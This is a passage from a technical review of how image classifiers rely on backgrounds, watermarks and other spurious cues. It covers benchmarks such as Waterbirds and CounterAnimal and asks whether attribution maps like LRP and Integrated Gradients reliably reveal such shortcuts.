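Backgrounds alone are clearly informative, but the three versions without objects don't all measure the same thing. A black silhouette still shows the object's shape, which probably explains why the second network does so much better on No-FG than on the black boxes. Even a box carries some information about the object, because its size depends on the object. A network that Xiao and colleagues trained only on cut-out objects correctly classified about 23% of the images in the two box versions, twice the rate of guessing.

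Networks react to large black areas, so a low score on Only-FG, the object-only version, may have little to do with the missing background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) puts cut-out objects on black, white and random-noise backgrounds. In the noise, fine detail is weaker than coarse detail, as in natural photographs. A result that holds on all three backgrounds is unlikely to come from one particular fill.

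The most useful comparison is between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Both contain pasted objects with rough edges, so the difference between them mainly reflects whether the background fits the class. Xiao and colleagues call this difference the background gap. It is 20.2 points for the first network and 14.3 for the second. Comparing Mixed-Rand with the unaltered pictures would overstate the effect of the background, at 32.4 and 20.7 points, because those differences include the damage from cutting and pasting.

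The gap could also understate the effect of backgrounds. ImageNet-9's classes are so broad that a penguin in a rainforest counts as a bird on a bird background. Some of the loss in accuracy between the original pictures and Mixed-Same may therefore come from separating an animal from its habitat rather than from rough edges.

A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had a background gap of only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training pictures explained the small gap. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by 2.3 points, and training on more pictures of the same nine groups hardly changed it, so they left the question open. Across the networks they compared, accuracy on backgrounds alone rose with ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy on objects with the wrong background rose even faster.

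### Backgrounds chosen to mislead

Xiao and colleagues also looked for the background most likely to make the network misclassify each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. Among the objects that were not insects, 67% were classified as insects on at least one insect background, and the most effective insect background caused this error for 52%.

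The 87.5% figure shows how vulnerable the networks are to someone who can choose the background, but it is a poor measure of how often they make ordinary mistakes. The test set has 3,600 pictures from classes other than the object's own. If the researchers tried all of these backgrounds, and each independently had about a 1 in 1,700 chance of causing an error, the network would misclassify 87.5% of the objects at least once. With random backgrounds, the network trained on the larger set still got 75.6% right.

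In unaltered photographs, the background helped much more often than it hurt. The network trained on ImageNet-9 classified about 35% of the test pictures correctly with their original backgrounds but incorrectly with random ones. This figure overstates how much the network needed context, since cutting and pasting caused some of the failures. The background appeared to mislead the network in only 3% of the pictures. In these, the network recognised the object on a random background but misclassified both the whole photograph and its background alone.

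### Photographs from new places

Pasting animals onto different backgrounds gives researchers control, but wildlife programs are used on real photographs. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps, which stay in one place and take a picture when something moves. All the pictures from one camera therefore have nearly the same background. Researchers can measure how well a network works in a new place, without editing the images, by testing it on new pictures from the cameras it was trained on and then on pictures from other cameras.

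Xiao and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that accuracy dropped substantially at the new places. The drop is direct evidence of a practical problem, but its cause is less certain than in the pasted pictures, because a new place can also change the light, the distance to the animal and the mix of species. Camera traps show how much accuracy falls in a new place, and ImageNet-9 complements them by showing that a change of background alone can lower it.

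If the training and test sets both contain pictures from the same cameras, a network can use a bush in the background as evidence for the animal that usually walks past it. Putting all of each camera's pictures in one set removes that advantage.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is the most commonly used benchmark for spurious correlations, according to Yang and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of one image collection and pasting them onto land and water scenes from another. In the training set, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. UrbanCars uses the same idea with two cues.

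A high average on such a collection can hide complete failure on the unusual combinations. Researchers therefore divide the pictures into groups by label and background, and report the lowest accuracy in any group:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over all labels y and backgrounds b of P(correct answer | y, b)

The table compares a rule that uses only the background with two versions of CLIP that Yang and colleagues tested. Neither version was trained on Waterbirds. The smaller processes images with a ResNet-50, and the larger with a vision transformer. The averages weight each group by its share of the training set, because the groups that are rare there make up a larger share of the test set.

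| Group | Training pictures | Background rule | Smaller CLIP | Larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 100% | 93.4% | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0% | 44.9% | 90.2% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0% | 59.0% | 34.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 100% | 91.6% | 55.6% |
| Weighted average | | 95.0% | 90.8% | 88.5% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 44.9% | 34.0% |

The background rule has the best average, although it uses no information about the birds. The smaller CLIP depends heavily on both bird and background. It predicts "landbird" for 45% of landbirds on water and 41% of waterbirds on land, so the two cues almost cancel out when they conflict.

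The larger CLIP model has lower worst-group accuracy than the smaller one, but changing the background affects it less. Its accuracy on landbirds drops 9 points when they are moved from land to water, compared with 49 for the smaller model, and its accuracy on waterbirds drops 22 points when they are moved from water to land, compared with 33. Its main problem is that it classifies too many birds as landbirds, even waterbirds on water. Finding out whether the background caused a low worst-group accuracy requires comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds.

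Waterbirds pastes cut-out birds onto chosen backgrounds, which controls the background exactly but leaves cut edges and birds of implausible size or position. MetaShift instead groups real photographs by their recorded surroundings. One of its tasks is especially close to the Kaggle photographs. In this task, most of the training cats are indoors and most of the training dogs are outdoors, and the test includes the opposite combinations. But indoor and outdoor photographs also differ in lighting and in how close the camera is to the animal, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed only to background features such as sofas and grass.

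Spawrious uses an image generator to draw dogs of several breeds in settings such as snow, jungle and beach. It can include any number of pictures of each combination and can reverse the pairing of breed and setting between training and testing. The pictures have no pasted edges, but the generator was also trained on photographs and may draw a breed differently in different settings, which would change the dog along with the background.

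### Whether CLIP avoids the problem

In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that their new model, CLIP, kept its accuracy much better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on several altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet. One explanation was that CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labels, so it had less opportunity to learn the dataset's quirks.

Wang and colleagues (2024) challenged this with CounterAnimal, a set of real animal photographs sorted by background, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP models lost more accuracy on the unusual backgrounds than models trained on ImageNet did. Wang and colleagues argue that the earlier tests covered ImageNet's spurious correlations, but that CLIP learned its own from pictures and captions on the web.

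The main objection to the comparison is that the researchers used a CLIP model to choose the photographs. They selected backgrounds that lowered its accuracy, so CLIP models were likely to do badly on the resulting set. Photographs chosen in the same way with an ImageNet model would probably favour CLIP. This objection weakens the claim that CLIP is less robust than ImageNet models, but not the claim that unusual backgrounds lower CLIP's accuracy.

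Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that CLIP still uses shortcuts, but different ones. Networks trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, often do badly at recognising blond hair on men, because few blond people in the collection are men. CLIP's accuracy did not fall for this group. But the smaller CLIP recognised only 30.8% of baby pacifiers in ImageNet's test pictures when there was no baby in the picture, 69.2 percentage points lower than when there was one. The percentages are consistent with 4 correct answers on 13 pictures without babies, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The gap was similar, at 62 points, on ImageNet's much larger training set.

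CLIP's failure on Waterbirds may also be partly due to the class names. Captions that contain "waterbird" probably accompany pictures of water more often than captions that name a particular species do. Testing CLIP with species names, then sorting its answers into landbirds and waterbirds, would show how much of the failure comes from the labels.

### Tests of chat models

*SpurLens* (2025) automates the search for companion objects that affect chatbots' answers about pictures. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, GPT-4 suggests 32 objects or settings that might appear with that class. The test then compares how often a chatbot recognises the class in the 50 pictures where a suggested feature is most evident and in the 50 where it is least evident. The result for each class is the largest of the 32 differences.

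For tench, the differences in the five models tested ranged from 5.3 points in GPT-4o-mini to 22.0 points in Llama 3.2, both for reeds. Fishing rods gave the largest difference in LLaVA 1.6, at 18.0 points. Llama 3.2 showed a difference of 36.0 points for grey whales, which it recognised more often when the picture contained a fisherman.

The smaller differences are weak evidence because each is the largest of 32. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the pictures whatever accompanies the animal. With 50 pictures in each group, chance would typically shift the difference for one feature by about 6 points, and the largest of 32 independent differences would average about 12 points. The features overlap and the accuracy varies, so the exact figure would differ, but a gap of 5 or 10 points needs confirmation on new pictures. A gap of 36 points is much harder to explain by chance.

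The results for gar, another fish, are more convincing because bait was the strongest feature in four of the five models, with differences of 12.0 to 27.3 points. However, the models used pictures from the same source, and photographs with bait may show the fish more clearly. Adding and removing bait in the same photographs would show whether the differences come from the bait itself or from a clearer view of the fish.

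*SpurLens* also measures the reverse error, in which a model reports an object that isn't there. For each class, it draws 5,000 pictures from the other 99 classes and compares false reports with and without the companion feature. This measure is closer to the bird feeder test and matters more for users who want to know whether an animal is present. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2 date from 2024, so neither set of results is a reliable estimate for the leading chatbots of late 2026.

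SpuriVerse (2025) starts from mistakes instead of suggested features. It collects questions about real pictures that a chat model answered wrongly, keeps those in which a spurious association seemed responsible, and adds generated pictures with the same association. This can reveal cues that nobody would have thought to list. But because the questions were chosen from known mistakes, the benchmark can't show how often chat models make them, and a low score partly reflects the selection. It is better suited to comparing models or to checking whether further training on some associations helps with others.

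### Whether a model should ignore the background

The main objection to removing background cues is that classifiers would get worse. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a model will often lose accuracy on ordinary tests if it cannot use a predictive but spurious feature, such as the food on a plate. Xiao and colleagues note that context may also be necessary when the object is blurred or distorted.

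As a remedy, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicted the class. The network classified 73.2% of unaltered photographs correctly, nearly 13 percentage points less than the network trained on unaltered photographs. The drop seems to support the objection, but the uninformative backgrounds and the cutting and pasting of objects may both have contributed to it. Comparing this network with another of theirs, which trained on pasted objects with backgrounds from the right class, separates the two effects.

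| Training pictures | Unaltered test | Mixed-Same test | Mixed-Rand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% |
| Pasted, background from the same class | 75.0% | 74.4% | 51.4% |
| Pasted, background from a random class | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% |

Most of the loss on unaltered photographs comes with the pasting. Between the two networks trained on pasted pictures, making the background uninformative cost only 1.8 points on unaltered photographs and 3.1 on Mixed-Same, and gained 20.2 points on Mixed-Rand. If a fraction q of the pictures in use had random backgrounds and the rest had backgrounds from the right class, the two networks would do equally well when

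3.1 × (1 − q) = 20.2 × q

This gives q ≈ 0.13, so in this experiment, ignoring the background works better once more than about one picture in eight has a random background.

The calculation applies to fairly clear objects in nine broad classes. In a camera-trap picture taken at night, the animal may provide so little evidence that the background is much more useful. The accuracy lost by ignoring the background also depends on the model. When Yang and colleagues adapted the smaller CLIP to Waterbirds, their method raised worst-group accuracy from 54.4% under standard classification training to 77.5%, but the weighted average fell from 93.5% to 84.7%. With the larger CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.1% to 89.7% and the average stayed at about 97%. The larger model could apparently learn enough about the birds to classify them without relying on the background.

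Their method explains only part of the improvement. It adds terms to CLIP's training that separate the background from the bird, but further training with CLIP's usual method gave the larger model the same worst-group accuracy of 89.7% and the smaller one 77.1%. Choosing the version of the model with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation pictures probably also helped, which requires someone to label the backgrounds of those pictures.

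A developer can often let a classifier use the background as evidence and adjust how much it counts. For an app that identifies pets in their owners' photographs, the developer would estimate how often dogs will be on sofas and cats on lawns, measure accuracy for each combination of animal and setting, and weight the results by how common each combination is. If nobody can estimate those shares, worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination the app handles worst, is the more cautious guide. An app that fails on most cats outdoors could still have a high average accuracy if nearly all the cats in its test pictures are indoors.

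## Whether explanation maps reveal that a model uses an artefact

Edit tests can check only cues that somebody already suspects. Attribution maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a model's answer, might reveal the others. If the highest values lie on a watermark instead of the animal, the user may discover an unsuspected artefact, as happened with the source tag on the PASCAL VOC horse photographs. Researchers disagree about how reliably this works, and the logo that Clark and colleagues added to cat and dog photographs provides a direct test.

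### How a map divides a score among the pixels

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that this describes the effect of a small change and doesn't explain the score itself. If a network already classifies an image as a dog with high confidence, making an ear slightly brighter may hardly change the score, even if that confidence depended on the ear.

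Integrated Gradients, a widely used method, compares the picture with a baseline, usually a completely black picture. It turns the baseline into the photograph step by step and averages each pixel's gradient along the way. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give the formula. If x is the picture, b the baseline and F the score, pixel i receives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

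where α rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the picture.

An invented picture has two pixels, a mid-grey one on the animal (x₁ = 0.5) and a white one in a logo (x₂ = 1). If the network's score for "dog" is F = x₁ + x₁x₂, this picture scores 1 and a black one scores 0. As the pixels brighten from black to their values in this picture, the gradient for the animal pixel, 1 + x₂, rises from 1 to 2, and the gradient for the logo pixel, x₁, rises from 0 to 0.5.

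| Pixel | Difference from black | Average gradient | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Logo | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The shares add up to 1, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. Integrated Gradients always has this property.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network from the score. Each unit divides the amount it has received among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its value. If a unit has received 0.6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they get 0.4 and 0.2. This repeats until the pixels are reached, and the total stays the same from layer to layer. Variants of LRP differ mainly in how they handle negative and very small contributions.

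### Maps that led to real artefacts

The horse pictures are the best evidence that a map can depend on the model as well as the picture. When Lapuschkin and colleagues made LRP maps of the same photographs for both of their classifiers, the deep network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the corner with the tag. Their edit tests were consistent with both sets of maps. However, LRP needs different rules for the two kinds of classifier, and the rules themselves could make the maps differ.

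Looking at maps one at a time is slow and can miss artefacts. A manual check of maps for all 20 PASCAL VOC classes did not reveal that the deep network used the padded borders of aeroplane pictures. The same researchers later found this with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps automatically. It computes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones. It then measures how clearly the groups separate and shows the distinct ones to a person.

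SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps into four groups: horses with riders; hurdles and other riding equipment; tags on upright pictures; and tags on wide pictures. The strongest argument for maps is that a person can find the tag this way without suspecting it beforehand, though they still have to recognise what the maps in a group have in common.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the method to collections as large as ImageNet, which they consider hopeless to search by hand. Once a group of maps points to an artefact, they train a simple classifier to recognise it from the network's internal measurements. A developer can then suppress that signal inside the network, or add the artefact to pictures of every class and continue training so that it no longer indicates a particular class. They report that these corrections substantially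 reduced reliance on artefacts, and they applied their analysis to ImageNet, a collection of faces and a collection of skin lesions.

Maps have also revealed odd strategies in video games. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a network that played Atari pinball better than people. Its maps highlighted a few high-scoring switches but not the flippers. Recorded games showed that this was because the network never used the flippers and instead scored by nudging the table so that the ball kept rolling over a switch. For another game, Breakout, they divided the average relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel by the average over the whole screen. These ratios changed during training. The ball and paddle look the same throughout, so their appearance alone can't explain the change.

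### Huskies, wolves and snow

A well-known explanation map showing a shortcut comes from a classifier that was deliberately trained badly. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, chose 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, on the outputs of an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise.

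They then showed ten of the classifier's answers to graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier had mistaken a wolf without snow for a husky and a husky in snow for a wolf. Afterwards the students saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, which showed the regions that LIME ranked as most important to each answer.

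| | Before the explanations | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably helped, but 12 students had already suspected snow from the pictures alone. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the change may come from further thought. More importantly, every student saw a classifier that did use snow, so the study can't show how often such an explanation would make people suspect a cue that a classifier ignores.

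The result came from a simple model trained on 20 hand-picked photographs, so it is not evidence that current deep neural networks tell wolves from huskies mainly by snow. Later accounts have nevertheless presented it as a finding about ordinary networks, and *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) cites it for that claim.

### From a marked watermark to a learned shortcut

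Someone who sees a bright watermark on a map and concludes that the network uses a shortcut is reasoning roughly like this:

1. The map marks the watermark.
2. If a map marks some pixels, those pixels contributed to the answer.
3. If a watermark contributes to the answer, the network learned in training that it goes with the class.
4. Therefore, the network has learned to use the watermark as a sign of the class.

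Premise 2 is false if the method gives high values to bright or sharp-edged pixels regardless of how the network uses them. Premise 3 is false if the network reacts to the watermark for some other reason. The training images may have contained no watermarks, or the network may use the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it to detect the fur underneath more clearly.

Successful examples only weakly support the argument when the cue is both informative and conspicuous. Clark and colleagues mention brain lesions and cancerous cells, which often stand out from the tissue around them. A method that merely highlighted conspicuous shapes would seem to work on such pictures. Testing the argument requires a cue that stays equally conspicuous while its relation to the label changes.

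### The same logo under three kinds of training

The logo used by Clark and colleagues was such a cue. It indicated a dog in the confounded training pictures, was uninformative in the balanced ones and was absent from the third version. They made maps for the trained networks on every test picture, with and without the logo. If maps reveal shortcuts, the logo should stand out much more in the maps of networks trained on the confounded pictures than in those of the other networks.

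To measure this, they defined the relative importance of the watermarked area:

RIW = (average importance of a pixel in the logo's area) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole picture)

A value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest of the picture. The logo covers 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance.

They used two variants of LRP (ε and αβ), Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution. Gradient SHAP resembles Integrated Gradients but adds random noise. Deconvolution passes a signal backwards through the network and drops negative values on the way. The table gives the average RIW for cat pictures.

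| Training pictures | Test picture | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | With logo | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced | With logo | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No logos | With logo | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Confounded | Without logo | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | Without logo | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
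| No logos | Without logo | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

For most methods, the value was around 2 when the logo was present and close to 1 when it wasn't, however the network was trained. The confounded networks had only slightly higher values than the balanced ones, for which the logo predicted nothing. The networks trained without any logos had the highest values, though they can't have learned a shortcut from the logo. The pattern was the same for dog pictures and when the logo was put in random places.

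The maps also don't show half of the shortcut. For a network trained on confounded pictures, a missing logo is evidence for "cat". On pictures without the logo, the area where it would be gets an almost average value, which is lower than in the networks that never saw a logo. A user who looked only at such pictures would have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

Across all three kinds of training in the study, the presence of the logo explains between 45% (Deconvolution) and 67% (LRP-ε) of the variation in RIW. The difference between confounded and balanced training explains 2% or 3%.

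The 3% figure understates the maps' performance, because half of the pictures behind it have no logo to mark. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard errors is that, among pictures with a logo, whether training was confounded or balanced explains about 10% to 20% of the variation, depending on the method. This means that if we draw a logo picture at random for each kind of network, the confounded network's map has the higher value about 67% to 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

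So the maps do contain some information about what the networks learned, and averaging over hundreds of pictures would show it clearly. But to use it, a developer would need to compare the network with a second one trained on balanced logos, and anyone who could train that second network would already know about the logo. A fixed threshold wouldn't work either, because the first networks it flagged would be those that never saw a logo.

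### Edges and brightness

If the maps mostly follow the logo's appearance, a procedure that uses no information about cats and dogs should produce similar maps. The Laplace edge filter did so in tests by Clark and colleagues. On cat pictures, its values were 1.79 with the logo and 1.07 without, both within the range of the attribution methods. Even the raw brightness of the pixels, used as a map, gave 1.40 and 0.97.

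The logo was clearly visible in the pattern that accounts for most of the variation among the explanation maps of 1,440 pictures with logos. This was true for every method and every kind of training.

A map that resembles an edge filter's output can still be accurate. Convolutional networks detect edges in their first layers, so an accurate map of what they use should contain many edges. But the resemblance shows that a plausible-looking map is poor evidence of what a network has learned, since the filter's output looks plausible too.

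Reversing the brightness scale, so that 1 stands for black and 0 for white, provides stronger evidence because it hardly affected the networks' scores. After the reversal, adding the logo lowered the importance that Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε assigned to its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same drop for the confounded and balanced networks, but no visible change for the networks trained without logos. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still assigned the area more importance when the logo was added, so two variants of LRP gave opposite results for the same networks.

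The formula for Integrated Gradients suggests why the reversal matters. In the two-pixel example, the white logo pixel changes from 1 to 0 and the grey animal pixel stays at 0.5. Suppose the network still gives the picture a score of 1. The baseline of zeros is now a white picture, which has a score of 2, so the pixels' attributions must sum to −1. The animal pixel's attribution is −1 and the logo pixel's is 0, because the logo pixel doesn't differ from the baseline, although the network uses it exactly as before.

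Both maps are technically correct, since one compares the photograph with a black image and the other with a white one. But a person looking for shortcuts needs a different baseline, the same photograph without the logo. Integrated Gradients then assigns the entire change in the score to the logo's pixels, because only they differ. An edit test already measures that change as the paired effect, so the map adds only how that effect is divided among parts of the logo. The user also has to know about the logo in advance to choose this baseline.

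The experiment with the lightness of whole pictures gave similar results. Four of the five methods assigned more importance to the lightness values in lightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of how the network was trained, even though dark and light pictures were equally informative in the confounded collection. The fifth method, deconvolution, assigned extra importance to lightness in both dark and light pictures, and only for the confounded networks, as a method that reveals shortcuts should. It did not succeed in this way in the logo experiment.

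### How much the logo experiment settles

Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuousness, which they call salience, is the main influence on these maps. Their experiment more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that a map marking the logo is not enough to show that the network learned a shortcut. Networks trained without the logo still classified animals less well when it appeared, so their maps may have marked it because it affected their classifications. In that case, premise 2 is true and the argument fails at premise 3.

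A balanced network might also use the logo, as a suppressor. To check whether the maps are accurate, one could add up the importance of the logo's pixels in each picture and compare the total with the change in the score when the logo is added. If the two agreed, the maps would be accurate even though they don't reveal shortcuts. The researchers ran every network on both versions of each test picture but don't report this comparison.

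The study used absolute values, which don't show whether the logo counts for or against "dog". A network that has learned the shortcut should treat the logo as evidence for "dog" in nearly every picture, while in a balanced network the logo's positive and negative contributions might largely cancel out. Seeing this difference would require signed values. Users often look at maps that show the sign, so the experiment may understate what they could learn.

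The networks were also all of one small type, and the methods ran on their default settings. Tuning might help, but Clark and colleagues reply that tuning a method to find the relevant structures requires pictures in which someone has already marked them, which is typically impossible in practice. Such tuning would also bias the method towards the marked features, so the method might miss a logo that nobody knew about.

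They also did not test SpRAy, which sorts pictures into groups for a person to examine. Even if the maps mainly followed conspicuous shapes, a tag that recurs in the corner of many horse pictures would still form a group. Someone could then count how often the tag appears in each class and remove it in an edit test. But the logo dominated the maps for every kind of training, so SpRAy might well produce a "logo" group for a network that doesn't use the logo as a sign of either animal. Such a group would be a reason to run the edit test, but could not replace it.

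There doesn't yet seem to be a published reply to the study, but the dispute predates it. Anders and colleagues, who favour maps, cite work in which researchers altered a model so that its maps became arbitrary while its answers stayed the same.

### Planted backgrounds and unknown cues

In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues placed every bird in a training set in front of the sky and every dog, taken from the Oxford pet pictures, in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it sorted pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy.

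Researchers compared maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marks only the background. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. When they compared the maps with maps of the background alone, all 15 scored at least 0.78. Most of the methods therefore marked a background that the network used. The test covered only a network with the shortcut, so the scores don't measure false alarms.

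People made limited use of the maps. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one. With Integrated Gradients, the median rating was 3 both for a sound classifier and for one that relied on backgrounds. With two other kinds of gradient map, the median was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for the faulty one. Most participants noticed that the faulty classifier's maps highlighted unexpected parts of the picture, but some still recommended it.

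In a later study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measured false alarms. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. To test whether a network used the cue, they added it to other pictures. If this moved more than 85% of them into the class the cue went with, they counted the network as relying on it. If none of the three cues moved as many as 10% of pictures into any class, they counted the network as normal.

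The table shows how closely the maps for tagged pictures resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. Each range covers four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients.

| Pictures | Networks that use the tag | Normal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the maps marked the tag about as strongly when the network did not rely on it as when it did. The simple gradient map came closer to the ideal for the normal network, at 0.76 against 0.71. These experiments included a ResNet-50, so the false alarms that Clark and colleagues found are unlikely to be peculiar to their small network. In the edit test, the tag rarely changed the normal networks' answers, which weakens the defence that the maps marked it because those networks were reacting to it, although it may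 still have changed their scores.

The blurred background caused the opposite problem. None of the methods reliably showed that a network relied on it, even though the researchers knew where to look. A blur has no edges and no bright pixels, so this failure fits the view that maps are biased towards conspicuous features.

The evidence on unknown cues is less clear than the study's title suggests. The researchers assumed that a user who doesn't know the cue would see only pictures without it. They compared the maps that networks with and without the shortcut produced for such pictures, and reasoned that nobody could detect the shortcut from very similar maps. When the cue was the tag, three of the four methods gave similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42, which the researchers class as mostly weak. The maps did differ, though perhaps no more than maps from any two separately trained networks. The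 assumption is also harsh, because about a fifth of the PASCAL VOC horses carry the tag, and a user who looked at 20 of them would almost certainly see it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, by contrast, that some explanations may be effective against unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a measure for comparing different kinds of explanation. Even if explanations of a faulty network differ measurably from those of a sound one, a developer with only one network has to recognise the fault without that comparison.

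Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers, and warned some of them that the classifiers might rely on spurious cues. Some participants saw maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw the training pictures that most influenced an answer, or scores for named concepts. A control group saw only the classifier's answers. The table gives median ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

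| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The researchers conclude, by a demanding standard, that only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the faulty classifier. People who saw maps rated the faulty classifier a point below the sound one, with or without a warning. The control group rated the two equally without a warning, and rated the faulty one higher with a warning. The maps seem to have raised some doubt, but too little to stop people from using the faulty classifier.

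### Concepts instead of pixels

The concept scores came from a method called TCAV. The user collects pictures with a property, such as a tag, and pictures without it. A simple classifier learns to separate the two sets using the network's internal activations, and this gives a direction that represents the property. TCAV then checks whether moving a picture's activations in that direction raises the score for a class.

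In the tests by Adebayo and colleagues, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes and gave no false alarms for normal networks, but it detected reliance on the blur less reliably. When the tag was not among the supplied concepts, the scores for the other concepts did not indicate a problem. TCAV can therefore be used to check a suspected cue, like an edit test. It can use real photographs that contain the cue instead of pasted imitations, but those photographs may differ from the others in more than the cue.

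A method from October 2026 tries to avoid the need to name each concept. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, describe each picture as a sum of elements from a large dictionary. For handwritten digits, the dictionary contained 800 short strokes and similar shapes, which a program had learned from the pictures. The method uses as few elements as it can for each picture and then divides the network's score among them. In its simplest form, it subtracts one element from the picture and measures how much the score changes:

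importance of element j = F(x) − F(x − αⱼdⱼ)

where dⱼ is the element and αⱼ is how strongly it appears in the picture. This is a small edit test, except that the dictionary supplies the edits. It has the usual weakness of edit tests, since a digit with a missing stroke may be an unfamiliar picture.

To test the method on shortcuts, Schnake and colleagues added a watermark (a stripe, a dotted line or a signature) to every 6 in the training pictures. They then removed the elements most closely associated with the watermark and trained new networks on the edited pictures. On test digits that carried the watermark equally often in every class, the best accuracy for each watermark was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean pictures. Removing pixels chosen by LRP worked less well and left visible grey patches.

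This experiment tests the removal of a known watermark, not the discovery of an unknown one, because the researchers chose the elements using a mask that already marked the watermark's position, as a stand-in for a person who had spotted it. The best results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried many numbers of elements and picked the one that did best in the final test. The paper treats the detection of shortcuts by attribution as well established, which Clark and colleagues dispute. Its evidence that the new networks don't rely on the watermark even includes maps in which the watermark no longer stands out, although the networks' accuracy on the evenly distributed watermarks is better evidence.

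Researchers could test whether the dictionary method helps people discover a shortcut by leaving out the mask. They could apply the method to one network trained with the watermark on a single digit and another trained with it on all ten, then ask people who hadn't been told about the watermark which network had learned a shortcut.
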